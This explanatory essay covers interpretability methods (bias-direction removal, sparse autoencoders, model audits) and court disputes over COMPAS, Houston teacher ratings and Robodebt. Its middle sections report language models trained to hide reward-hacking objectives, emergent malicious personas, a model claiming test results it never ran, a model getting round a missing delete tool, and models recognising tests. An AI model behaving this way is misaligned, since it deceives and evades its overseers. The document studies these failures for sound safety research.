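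Developers can also check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether image sharpness or contrast alone can separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. These features separated the cases in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Adding more images does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

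Retraining has had mixed results. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real X-rays and edited versions of them, which improved the AUC by 3–19% on the two collections used for internal tests and by 1–11% on outside data for five of six diseases. However, each edited image had only one added disease, and the model learned to underestimate other diseases when one was present. Muhumuza and Kalenzi retrained all the layers of their network on X-rays, but the attention head still focused on the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

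Many other methods are designed to remove all trace of a shortcut from the network's internal representations. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that this can also discard useful information, and they correct the final score instead. Suppose three-quarters of the training patients with a chest drain had a collapsed lung, compared with a quarter of those without a drain. The network learns to start from odds of 3 to 1 when it detects a drain and 1 to 3 when it does not. In simplified form, the correction divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the rest. A score of 75% for a patient with a drain becomes 50%, and a score of 50% for a patient without one becomes 75%.

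Before the correction, one network had an AUC of 0.995 when the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, but only 0.23 when this was reversed. After the correction, the AUC was 0.73 in both cases. The network had therefore learned something about the disease, though far less than the AUC of 0.995 suggested. The test used only 100 images. The method also works only if developers know about the shortcut and someone records whether each new patient has a drain.

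*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes using AI agents to search for shortcuts inside a network that detects collapsed lungs. For each internal representation, an agent sees the five X-rays that activate it most strongly and rates from 0 to 10 how likely the representation is to be a shortcut. The agents' instructions already explain the problem with chest drains, so finding the drains would show that the agents can confirm a suspected shortcut, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

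## Finding and changing unwanted representations inside language models

The correction for chest drains worked only because developers already knew about the shortcut. Employers who use language models to screen job applicants also know some faults to look for, such as favouring candidates by race or gender. A large language model has no readable list of terms, but researchers can search its internal activity for a representation of race and try to neutralise it. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and compared the result with telling the models not to discriminate.

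### Race and gender in job screening

Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés from the information technology sector and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the name on each résumé so that it seemed to come from a Black or a white applicant, or from a man or a woman. They measured bias as the gap between the two groups' interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, which ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The figures below are averages over the four instructions.

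The instructions seemed to work when the prompt contained little else, and the gaps were about two percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the commercial models had to reason before answering, but a bias returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

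Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity from Meta's careers page caused it, but removing that language made little difference. None of the models' written reasons mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have exposed the bias.

The first tests missed the bias, as the safety argument would predict, but a more realistic test was enough to find it. Karvonen and Marks looked inside the models to repair them.

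### Removing a direction

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word in a text. These numbers are coordinates in a space with many dimensions, and a concept such as race often corresponds roughly to one direction in that space. To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on two groups of texts that signal different races, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other.

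Suppose activations had only three numbers and the two averages were (4, 7, 2) and (1, 3, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). To see how far a new activation *h* extends in this direction, multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in *v* and add up the results, which gives *h*·*v*. Subtracting that much of *v* removes the direction:

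*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

The table applies this to two invented applications that are identical except for the name.

| | With one name | With the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation *h* | (5, 5, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| *h*·*v* | 7 | 2 |
| After removing the direction | (0.8, −0.6, 1) | (0.8, −0.6, 1) |
| After moving to the midpoint | (4.1, 3.8, 1) | (4.1, 3.8, 1) |

The activations become identical, so the later layers cannot treat the two applications differently. In a real model, the name would probably also change the activation in other directions, so some difference would remain.

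Removing a direction completely can damage a model. In the example, the two group averages extend 8 and 3 units along *v*, so a value of 0 is typical of neither group. When Karvonen and Marks tried complete removal on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers. They therefore moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups, *b*, which is 5.5 in the example:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v* − *b*)*v*.

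They did this for race and gender at every layer and every word, after adjusting each direction for how much the individual numbers normally vary.

Karvonen and Marks estimated the directions from short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, but the edit also worked on real résumés. They tested it on four models with public weights, and the remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

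The edit also reduced a bias that deleting names from résumés would not have removed. When anonymous résumés mentioned membership of a college alumni group, the models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

To measure the cost to general ability, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

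| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

This is good evidence that developers can repair a known fault by editing a model's activations, and that doing so can be more reliable than giving the model an instruction. But the experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed job description. In an earlier attempt that Karvonen and Marks cite, erasing race from two smaller models removed about half of the bias and worked poorly with new prompts. An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot edit its activations and would depend on the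 developer to do it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Karvonen and Marks knew which attributes they wanted to neutralise and had labelled examples of each. Developers who don't know what they are looking for often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many candidate representations without any labels. As Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues explain in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, it looks for a way to rebuild each activation by adding together a few directions from a large collection:

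*ĥ* = *c* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation, *c* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is one of the directions and *a*ᵢ, which is never negative, is the amount of it that this activation contains. Researchers call each of these candidates a latent, or sometimes a feature, although it is not an input like the features of a credit model. A common form of training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

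‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *a*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on total activity, weighted by λ. The penalty keeps most latents at zero for any given word.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could combine 3 units of (1, 0) with 4 units of (0, 1), or use 5 units of (0.6, 0.8) alone. Both reconstructions are exact, but the single latent incurs a smaller penalty because its total is 5 rather than 7. If (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for race, the autoencoder has isolated it without anyone specifying race in advance.

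To name a latent, researchers or another language model read the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The name is only an interpretation, and the latent may not match anything the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true components they knew. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those components, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the true components. Changing a latent and observing what the model does is a better test.

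### Bad advice and a "toxic persona"

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this test to investigate a fault called emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found that after further training on insecure computer code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

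The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o. They then looked for the latents responsible in four steps:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 questions likely to draw out malicious answers, and recorded the average activity of every latent.
2. They selected the 1,000 latents whose activity had increased most.
3. They added each latent's direction to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious. For the most influential latents, they also subtracted the direction in the retrained models to see whether the malicious answers stopped.
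4. They read the passages that activated the most influential latents.

Ten latents had strong effects. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get around a chatbot's restrictions by asking it to play a role. Wang and colleagues named this latent the "toxic persona". Several others related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give wrong advice, so training on wrong advice strengthens the representations of such characters, which then affect the model's answers to everything else. The steering results support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar latents in four models with public weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).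 Strengthening individual latents caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and changing latents in misaligned models returned those models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for possible sources of these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Inspection also gave an earlier warning than testing. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. The toxic persona latent became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, but scores on the test for malicious answers stayed at zero until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero on the same test. Broader tests did find increased deception in that model, so it scored zero partly because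 the first test was narrow.

Wang and colleagues retrained a model that had become malicious through training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Subtracting the toxic persona direction also suppressed the malicious answers, but a developer could have fixed the model with good data without knowing about the latent.

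Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because the extra training was brief and they already knew about the bad behaviour and had questions that reliably produced it. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked the latents using the training examples but not the 44 questions. The toxic persona and three sarcastic latents were still among the top 100. A person reading that list might have become suspicious, but the researchers did not know how they would have worked out which latents mattered without questions that elicited the behaviour.

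### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can test whether inspection reveals unknown faults by planting a fault in a model and hiding it from the people looking for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

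Interpretability's contribution is less clear. Marks, who also co-wrote the hiring paper, later said in an online discussion that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders in this audit. He said the training data had been easier to understand without looking inside the model than the researchers had realised. The audit is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but not that they need interpretability to do it.

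Investigators may not have useful training data to search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an audit without such data. The auditor had to identify the hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Anthropic notes that in its earlier experiments, interpretability tools had worked by helping the auditor trace the habits back to the training data.

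The new tool, a natural language autoencoder, replaces latents with ordinary text. One copy of the language model describes an activation in writing, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Without access to the training data, an auditor with this tool found the motivation 12–15% of the time. An auditor without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is a large relative improvement, but the auditor with the tool still failed at least 85% of the time, and Anthropic was testing its own method.

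*AuditBench* covers many more faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and half from sample conversations demonstrating it. The team also trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

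| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that chooses the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Changing activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The agent could also hold ordinary conversations when it had one of the other tools. The three best tools need no access to activations.

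Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training against confession, they reduced success by 3 to 4 points on average. The honesty tool did worst because it often made models admit to faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

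Evidence from inside a model may not lead to the right conclusion, as individual cases show. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose latents related to regulation and criticism of government. With the helper that chooses opening words, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model, when it could not solve a programming problem, wrote code that merely produced the tests' expected answers. The autoencoder found latents related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault.

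A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that improved agents could narrow this gap. They also warn that faults planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop in ordinary training. Questioning a model can also miss problems. In another audit they cite, people who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

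### When simpler methods do as well

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders before testing whether these were better than simpler tools at a practical task. The task was to recognise harmful requests to a chatbot, including disguised ones. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

The simple tool was a linear probe, which works much like a logistic regression on the numbers in an activation. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with disguises that had not appeared in training. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999. The team had expected probes that used only a few latents to do better on the new examples, because they would ignore irrelevant patterns. However, probes that used a single latent did worse, and those that used up to 50 were nearly perfect on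 familiar examples but less reliable on new ones.

The autoencoder's latents helped the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless collection contained questions. A probe could have learned this shortcut and looked accurate on this data but failed on harmful questions. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from this discovery.

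Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods were about as good as sparse autoencoders at exposing misleading patterns and poor-quality data. According to Smith and colleagues, one of these methods was to read the passages of text to which a linear probe responds most strongly. This is still a form of inspection, so the finding counts against sparse autoencoders more than against interpretability.

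Smith and colleagues concluded that their field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, though they still thought them useful for investigating mysterious failures. In the discussion that followed, Marks objected that their experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it uses few latents, which could be false even if the latents were perfect. Marks saw more promise in using latents to remove an unwanted influence when developers have no data that isolates it. Researchers had already done this to stop a model from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies.

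Marks conceded that deleting gendered words had also worked well for the biographies. Another participant doubted that developers would often lack the data they needed if they put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability. The hiring study gives this doubt some support, since Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using only invented examples and simple averages.

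### Inspecting models before release

By 2026, Anthropic was using these methods on its own commercial models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitored the model's training. Staff first identified latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. A program regularly sampled records of training tasks and flagged those in which one of these latents was unusually active. Other Claude models sorted the flagged records, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

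In one record, a latent that staff had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model emptied some files. The task required deleting the files, but because of a bug the model had no tool to delete them. Emptying them solved the task, and Anthropic was concerned that rewarding this could teach the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere. Someone checking the task's list of tools might have found the same bug, but the latent helped reviewers find this record among a great many. Anthropic says it corrected some of the training problems it found this way.

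Inspection can also help trace a visible fault to its cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described an audit in which an AI investigator used the same tool. In one conversation, an early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. The model had no means of running code, so anyone who knew that would have recognised the claim as false without the tool. The text decoded from the model's activations included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which adds evidence that the model internally represented the results as invented. A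 developer might correct that differently from an honest error.

Anthropic found other worrying patterns, such as the model taking a forbidden action and describing it as routine, but concluded that none indicated significant misalignment. Most of the conversations in this audit came from the same early version of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them. The audit was therefore better suited to explaining known incidents than to discovering faults that had not affected the model's behaviour.

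### Checking that a repair worked

Developers can now find some faults by inspection and repair some known faults, but they still confirm repairs mainly by retesting the model's behaviour, as Karvonen and Marks did with their hiring tests. Narrow tests can be misleading here too. When Wang and colleagues asked their repaired models a wider range of questions, they found that every type of bad behaviour had decreased, but some types remained above normal levels. The model retrained on health advice no longer gave most of its malicious answers, but it still wrote insecure code, its original fault, more often than the model retrained on secure code.

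Asking a model about its faults is an even weaker check. In *AuditBench*, training against confession made the models much less likely to admit to their hidden behaviours, but the behaviours continued.

Removing a latent related to rule-breaking could make a model more dangerous. Anthropic found that strengthening such latents in Claude Mythos Preview made destructive actions more likely in some situations and less likely in others, apparently because it sometimes led the model to be cautious or refuse.

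Behavioural tests also become less reliable if a model acts differently when it detects a test. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, text that a natural language autoencoder decoded from its activations showed signs that it recognised the test 16% of the time, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% for a sample of real conversations. If these readings are right, inspecting activations can show developers when to trust a good test result less. But natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details, and these errors are harder to catch when they concern the model's internal reasoning than when they concern the conversation. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to corroborate them with other methods before relying on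 them.

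## Disputed decisions: a sentencing score, teacher ratings and Australian welfare debts

People scored by a model usually cannot inspect, rerun or retrain it as its developers can, and they know only what the organisation using it discloses. The argument from contestability depends on these people needing reasons before they can challenge a decision, and on an interpretable model supplying those reasons. Courts have heard disputes that test both assumptions, over a risk score used in a criminal sentence in Wisconsin, ratings of schoolteachers in Texas, and the Australian government's demands that people repay welfare benefits.

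### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The judge then received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. It gave Loomis high scores, on a scale of one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

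Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not check whether the score was accurate. Northpointe, which designed COMPAS, regarded it as a trade secret and did not disclose how the tool weighed the answers or calculated the scores. An expert witness for Loomis testified that a judge could not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and neither could settle the point because the formula was secret. Loomis contended that COMPAS treated gender as a risk factor, while the state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender.

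In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating the defendant's right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The justices accepted that a sentence must rest on accurate information and that defendants may check that information. But Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests. He could have disputed any of the answers or pointed to other facts that made the score look wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

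The ruling set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the company has kept the weights and the calculation secret;
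- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and any such tool needs constant monitoring;
- its designers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings did not change Loomis's sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The warnings may not help later defendants much either, because a judge who knows that a score could be unreliable still can't tell whether it is too high or too low for the person in court. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly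 asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her objection, to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy.

### What Loomis could and could not check

The right to check one's answers is worth something, because a wrong input can be a ground for reversing a decision. According to Rudin, typing errors seem to be common in COMPAS assessments and have sometimes determined the outcome of bail decisions. The calculation requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistyped only 1% of them, more than half of all assessments would contain at least one error. Assuming that the errors are independent, the share is

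1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

The 1% is Rudin's illustration, and the true rate may be higher or lower.

However, Loomis's report listed only 21 answers, and even a defendant who finds a mistake among them can't tell whether it changed the score. The justices relied on a guide in which Northpointe says the scores depend largely on criminal history, but Rudin cites an analysis suggesting they don't depend on it heavily. If that is right, correcting the number of arrests might have made little difference to Loomis's score, and the answers that mattered most could have been ones he never saw.

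Rudin also points out that COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is. Judges have to do that themselves, and many may not know they need to.

### Three rules that predict as well as COMPAS

Northpointe's secrecy would be easier to defend if only a complicated formula could do the job. Rudin's short rules predict whether someone will be arrested within two years, and the first rule that applies to a person decides the answer:

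1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. If the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. If the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program found these rules by searching for the list that best balanced accuracy against length on records from Broward County, Florida. On those records, the rules produced false alarms and missed arrests at rates similar to those of COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had already reported in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

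Matching COMPAS is not a high standard. The Wisconsin justices cited a 2010 Californian study in which COMPAS's general scale reached 0.70, the conventional standard for such tools, but its violence scale fell short. Results from one Florida county also don't show how the rules would perform in Wisconsin. But they do make it hard to argue that courts need a secret formula to be accurate.

The rules would probably not have given Loomis a better score. If his 12 arrests count as earlier offences, the third rule predicts another arrest. But he would have known the reason for the prediction and everything the rule left out, and his lawyer could have used that information in his argument.

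COMPAS itself might be just as easy to follow. Experts designed it by hand, without a machine-learning algorithm, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The obstacle in the Loomis case was that Northpointe would not reveal the formula. Nobody showed that it was too complex to understand. Rudin sees a commercial reason for the secrecy, since a company has no obvious way to make money from three free rules.

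Outsiders who try to reconstruct a secret formula can get it wrong. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the Broward County scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, and that a linear model could mistake their effect for an effect of race. ProPublica's other main finding was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but this second finding does not rely on a guess about the formula. Anyone can test it by comparing scores with later arrests.

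### Ratings that teachers could not recalculate

Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret calculation. Between 2011 and 2015, their school district rated many of them partly on how much their students improved in standardised tests. The software company SAS calculated a "value-added" score by comparing the average progress of a teacher's students with the average for the same grade or course across the state. This score was divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to give an index. Teachers with an index below −2 were placed in the lowest of five categories.

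Suppose a teacher's students improved by 3 points less than expected. If the standard error is 1.50, the index is −2.00, which belongs in the second-lowest category. Miscalculating the standard error as 1.49, a mistake of a hundredth of a point, would change the index to −2.01 and move the teacher into the lowest category.

The district added low scores to its list of grounds for not renewing a contract, and it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it considered ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. The union named 12 members whom the district had wanted to remove because of low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without going through termination proceedings.

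A teacher who wanted to check a rating needed the equations, the computer code and the test results behind it. SAS kept its method secret even from the district (Education Week, 2017), and the district did not audit the results. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them. To recalculate one teacher's score, it would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's.

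The union and individual teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to dismiss their claim that the system denied them due process. The judge, Stephen Smith, reasoned in steps:

1. A teacher with a contract has a form of property in the job, and the state may not take property away without due process.
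2. Due process requires the employer to give the cause of a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in it.
3. A score can be wrong because of mistyped data or faulty code, and one teacher's score depends on the data for all the others.
4. Teachers without access to the data and the code therefore cannot show an error in their scores.

The closest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. An appeals court held that they needed the chance to run a test of their own, even though they had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had questioned its director.

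The district replied that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that protecting those secrets did not justify violating employees' rights. A public body that can't use a secret algorithm fairly for such decisions has to stop using it for them, and the company can keep its secret.

Smith rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers. He wrote that governments may use "blunt tools" as long as there is some rational connection with their aim. The ruling therefore supported a teacher's right to check that SAS had calculated a score correctly, but not a challenge to test results as a measure of teaching.

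The case was settled before trial. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge the scores. It also agreed to pay $237,000 towards legal costs and to set up a panel of district and teaching staff to advise on teacher appraisals. The union expected the agreement to end such dismissals in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

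### Why the teachers did better than Loomis

The most important difference between the cases was the score's role in the decision. Loomis's judge gave other reasons for the sentence and said that the score had not changed it. In Houston, a low score was itself an official ground for a teacher to lose their job, and Smith thought it "beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely ignore the score. In a footnote, he described Loomis as a case in which the score had not determined the outcome.

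Loomis could also check some of what went into his score, but a teacher could not verify a rating without data about thousands of other people. Loomis wanted a court to undo his sentence, while the teachers wanted to stop a policy and so only had to show that it posed a realistic threat to their jobs. Smith was deciding whether the teachers' case should go to trial, which meant viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to them, and the district might have done better later.

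None of these differences depends on how easy the models were to understand. COMPAS was apparently the simpler of the two, yet the person who challenged it lost. The teachers' problem was that they could not repeat the calculation of their ratings. An independent expert with SAS's code and data could have confirmed or corrected a rating even if no teacher could follow the mathematics. A published formula would not have let the teachers check their ratings without the other students' results.

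### Debts from a simple average

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even simple arithmetic can be hard to challenge. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an automated system to look for welfare recipients it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for a longer period, often a year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income a person had declared for a fortnight, the system could treat the difference as undeclared earnings.

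A person might earn A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work and then claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring no income.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent undeclared income per fortnight | None, as no benefits claimed | A$500 |

Averaging assigns half the wages to fortnights when the person earned nothing, creating A$6,500 of false income. Suppose the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, a rate invented for this example. The system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in all. A standard 10% penalty would bring the debt to A$2,860, although the person had followed the rules.

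Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. But many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, which is often why they need benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

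### Proving that a debt did not exist

Until 2015, when the government compared tax records with declared income, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments. Under Robodebt, the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to prove that the average was wrong. These figures come from the public inquiry's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), part of which the Tasmanian Times reprinted.

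People might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had since closed. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It sent many of the letters to old addresses, and in trials in 2015 only about 40% of people made contact. If someone did not reply, the system used the average.

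Replying could also lead to a debt. The website showed people their total earnings and asked them to confirm the figure. Many confirmed it because it was correct for the year, without being warned that the system would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

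Deanna Amato learned of a debt of A$2,754 only after the government took her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) explains that the letters had gone to an old address. She challenged the debt in court with the organisation's help. The government recalculated it as A$1.48, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2019, the government accepted a court order stating that there had been no evidence that the average matched her real income.

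### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

Robodebt is an imperfect example of an understandable rule because the debt notices did not explain the calculation, so few people who received one could have known that averaging was to blame. But this secrecy did not last. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the responsible minister about the errors that averaging caused. Newspapers soon carried many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

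Government lawyers had already advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. Officials had given him a false account of why the earlier advice no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had corruptly misled colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal and that another had corruptly misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corruption.

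Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and several of its members ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department complied in each of those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal the rulings, though an appeal might have produced a decision that was harder to ignore. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn that it had already accepted the same argument.

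The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, and the following year it promised to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led to a larger settlement, with A$475 million in compensation. The court approved this settlement in June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, and it covers some people whose relatives' deaths were connected to a debt. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

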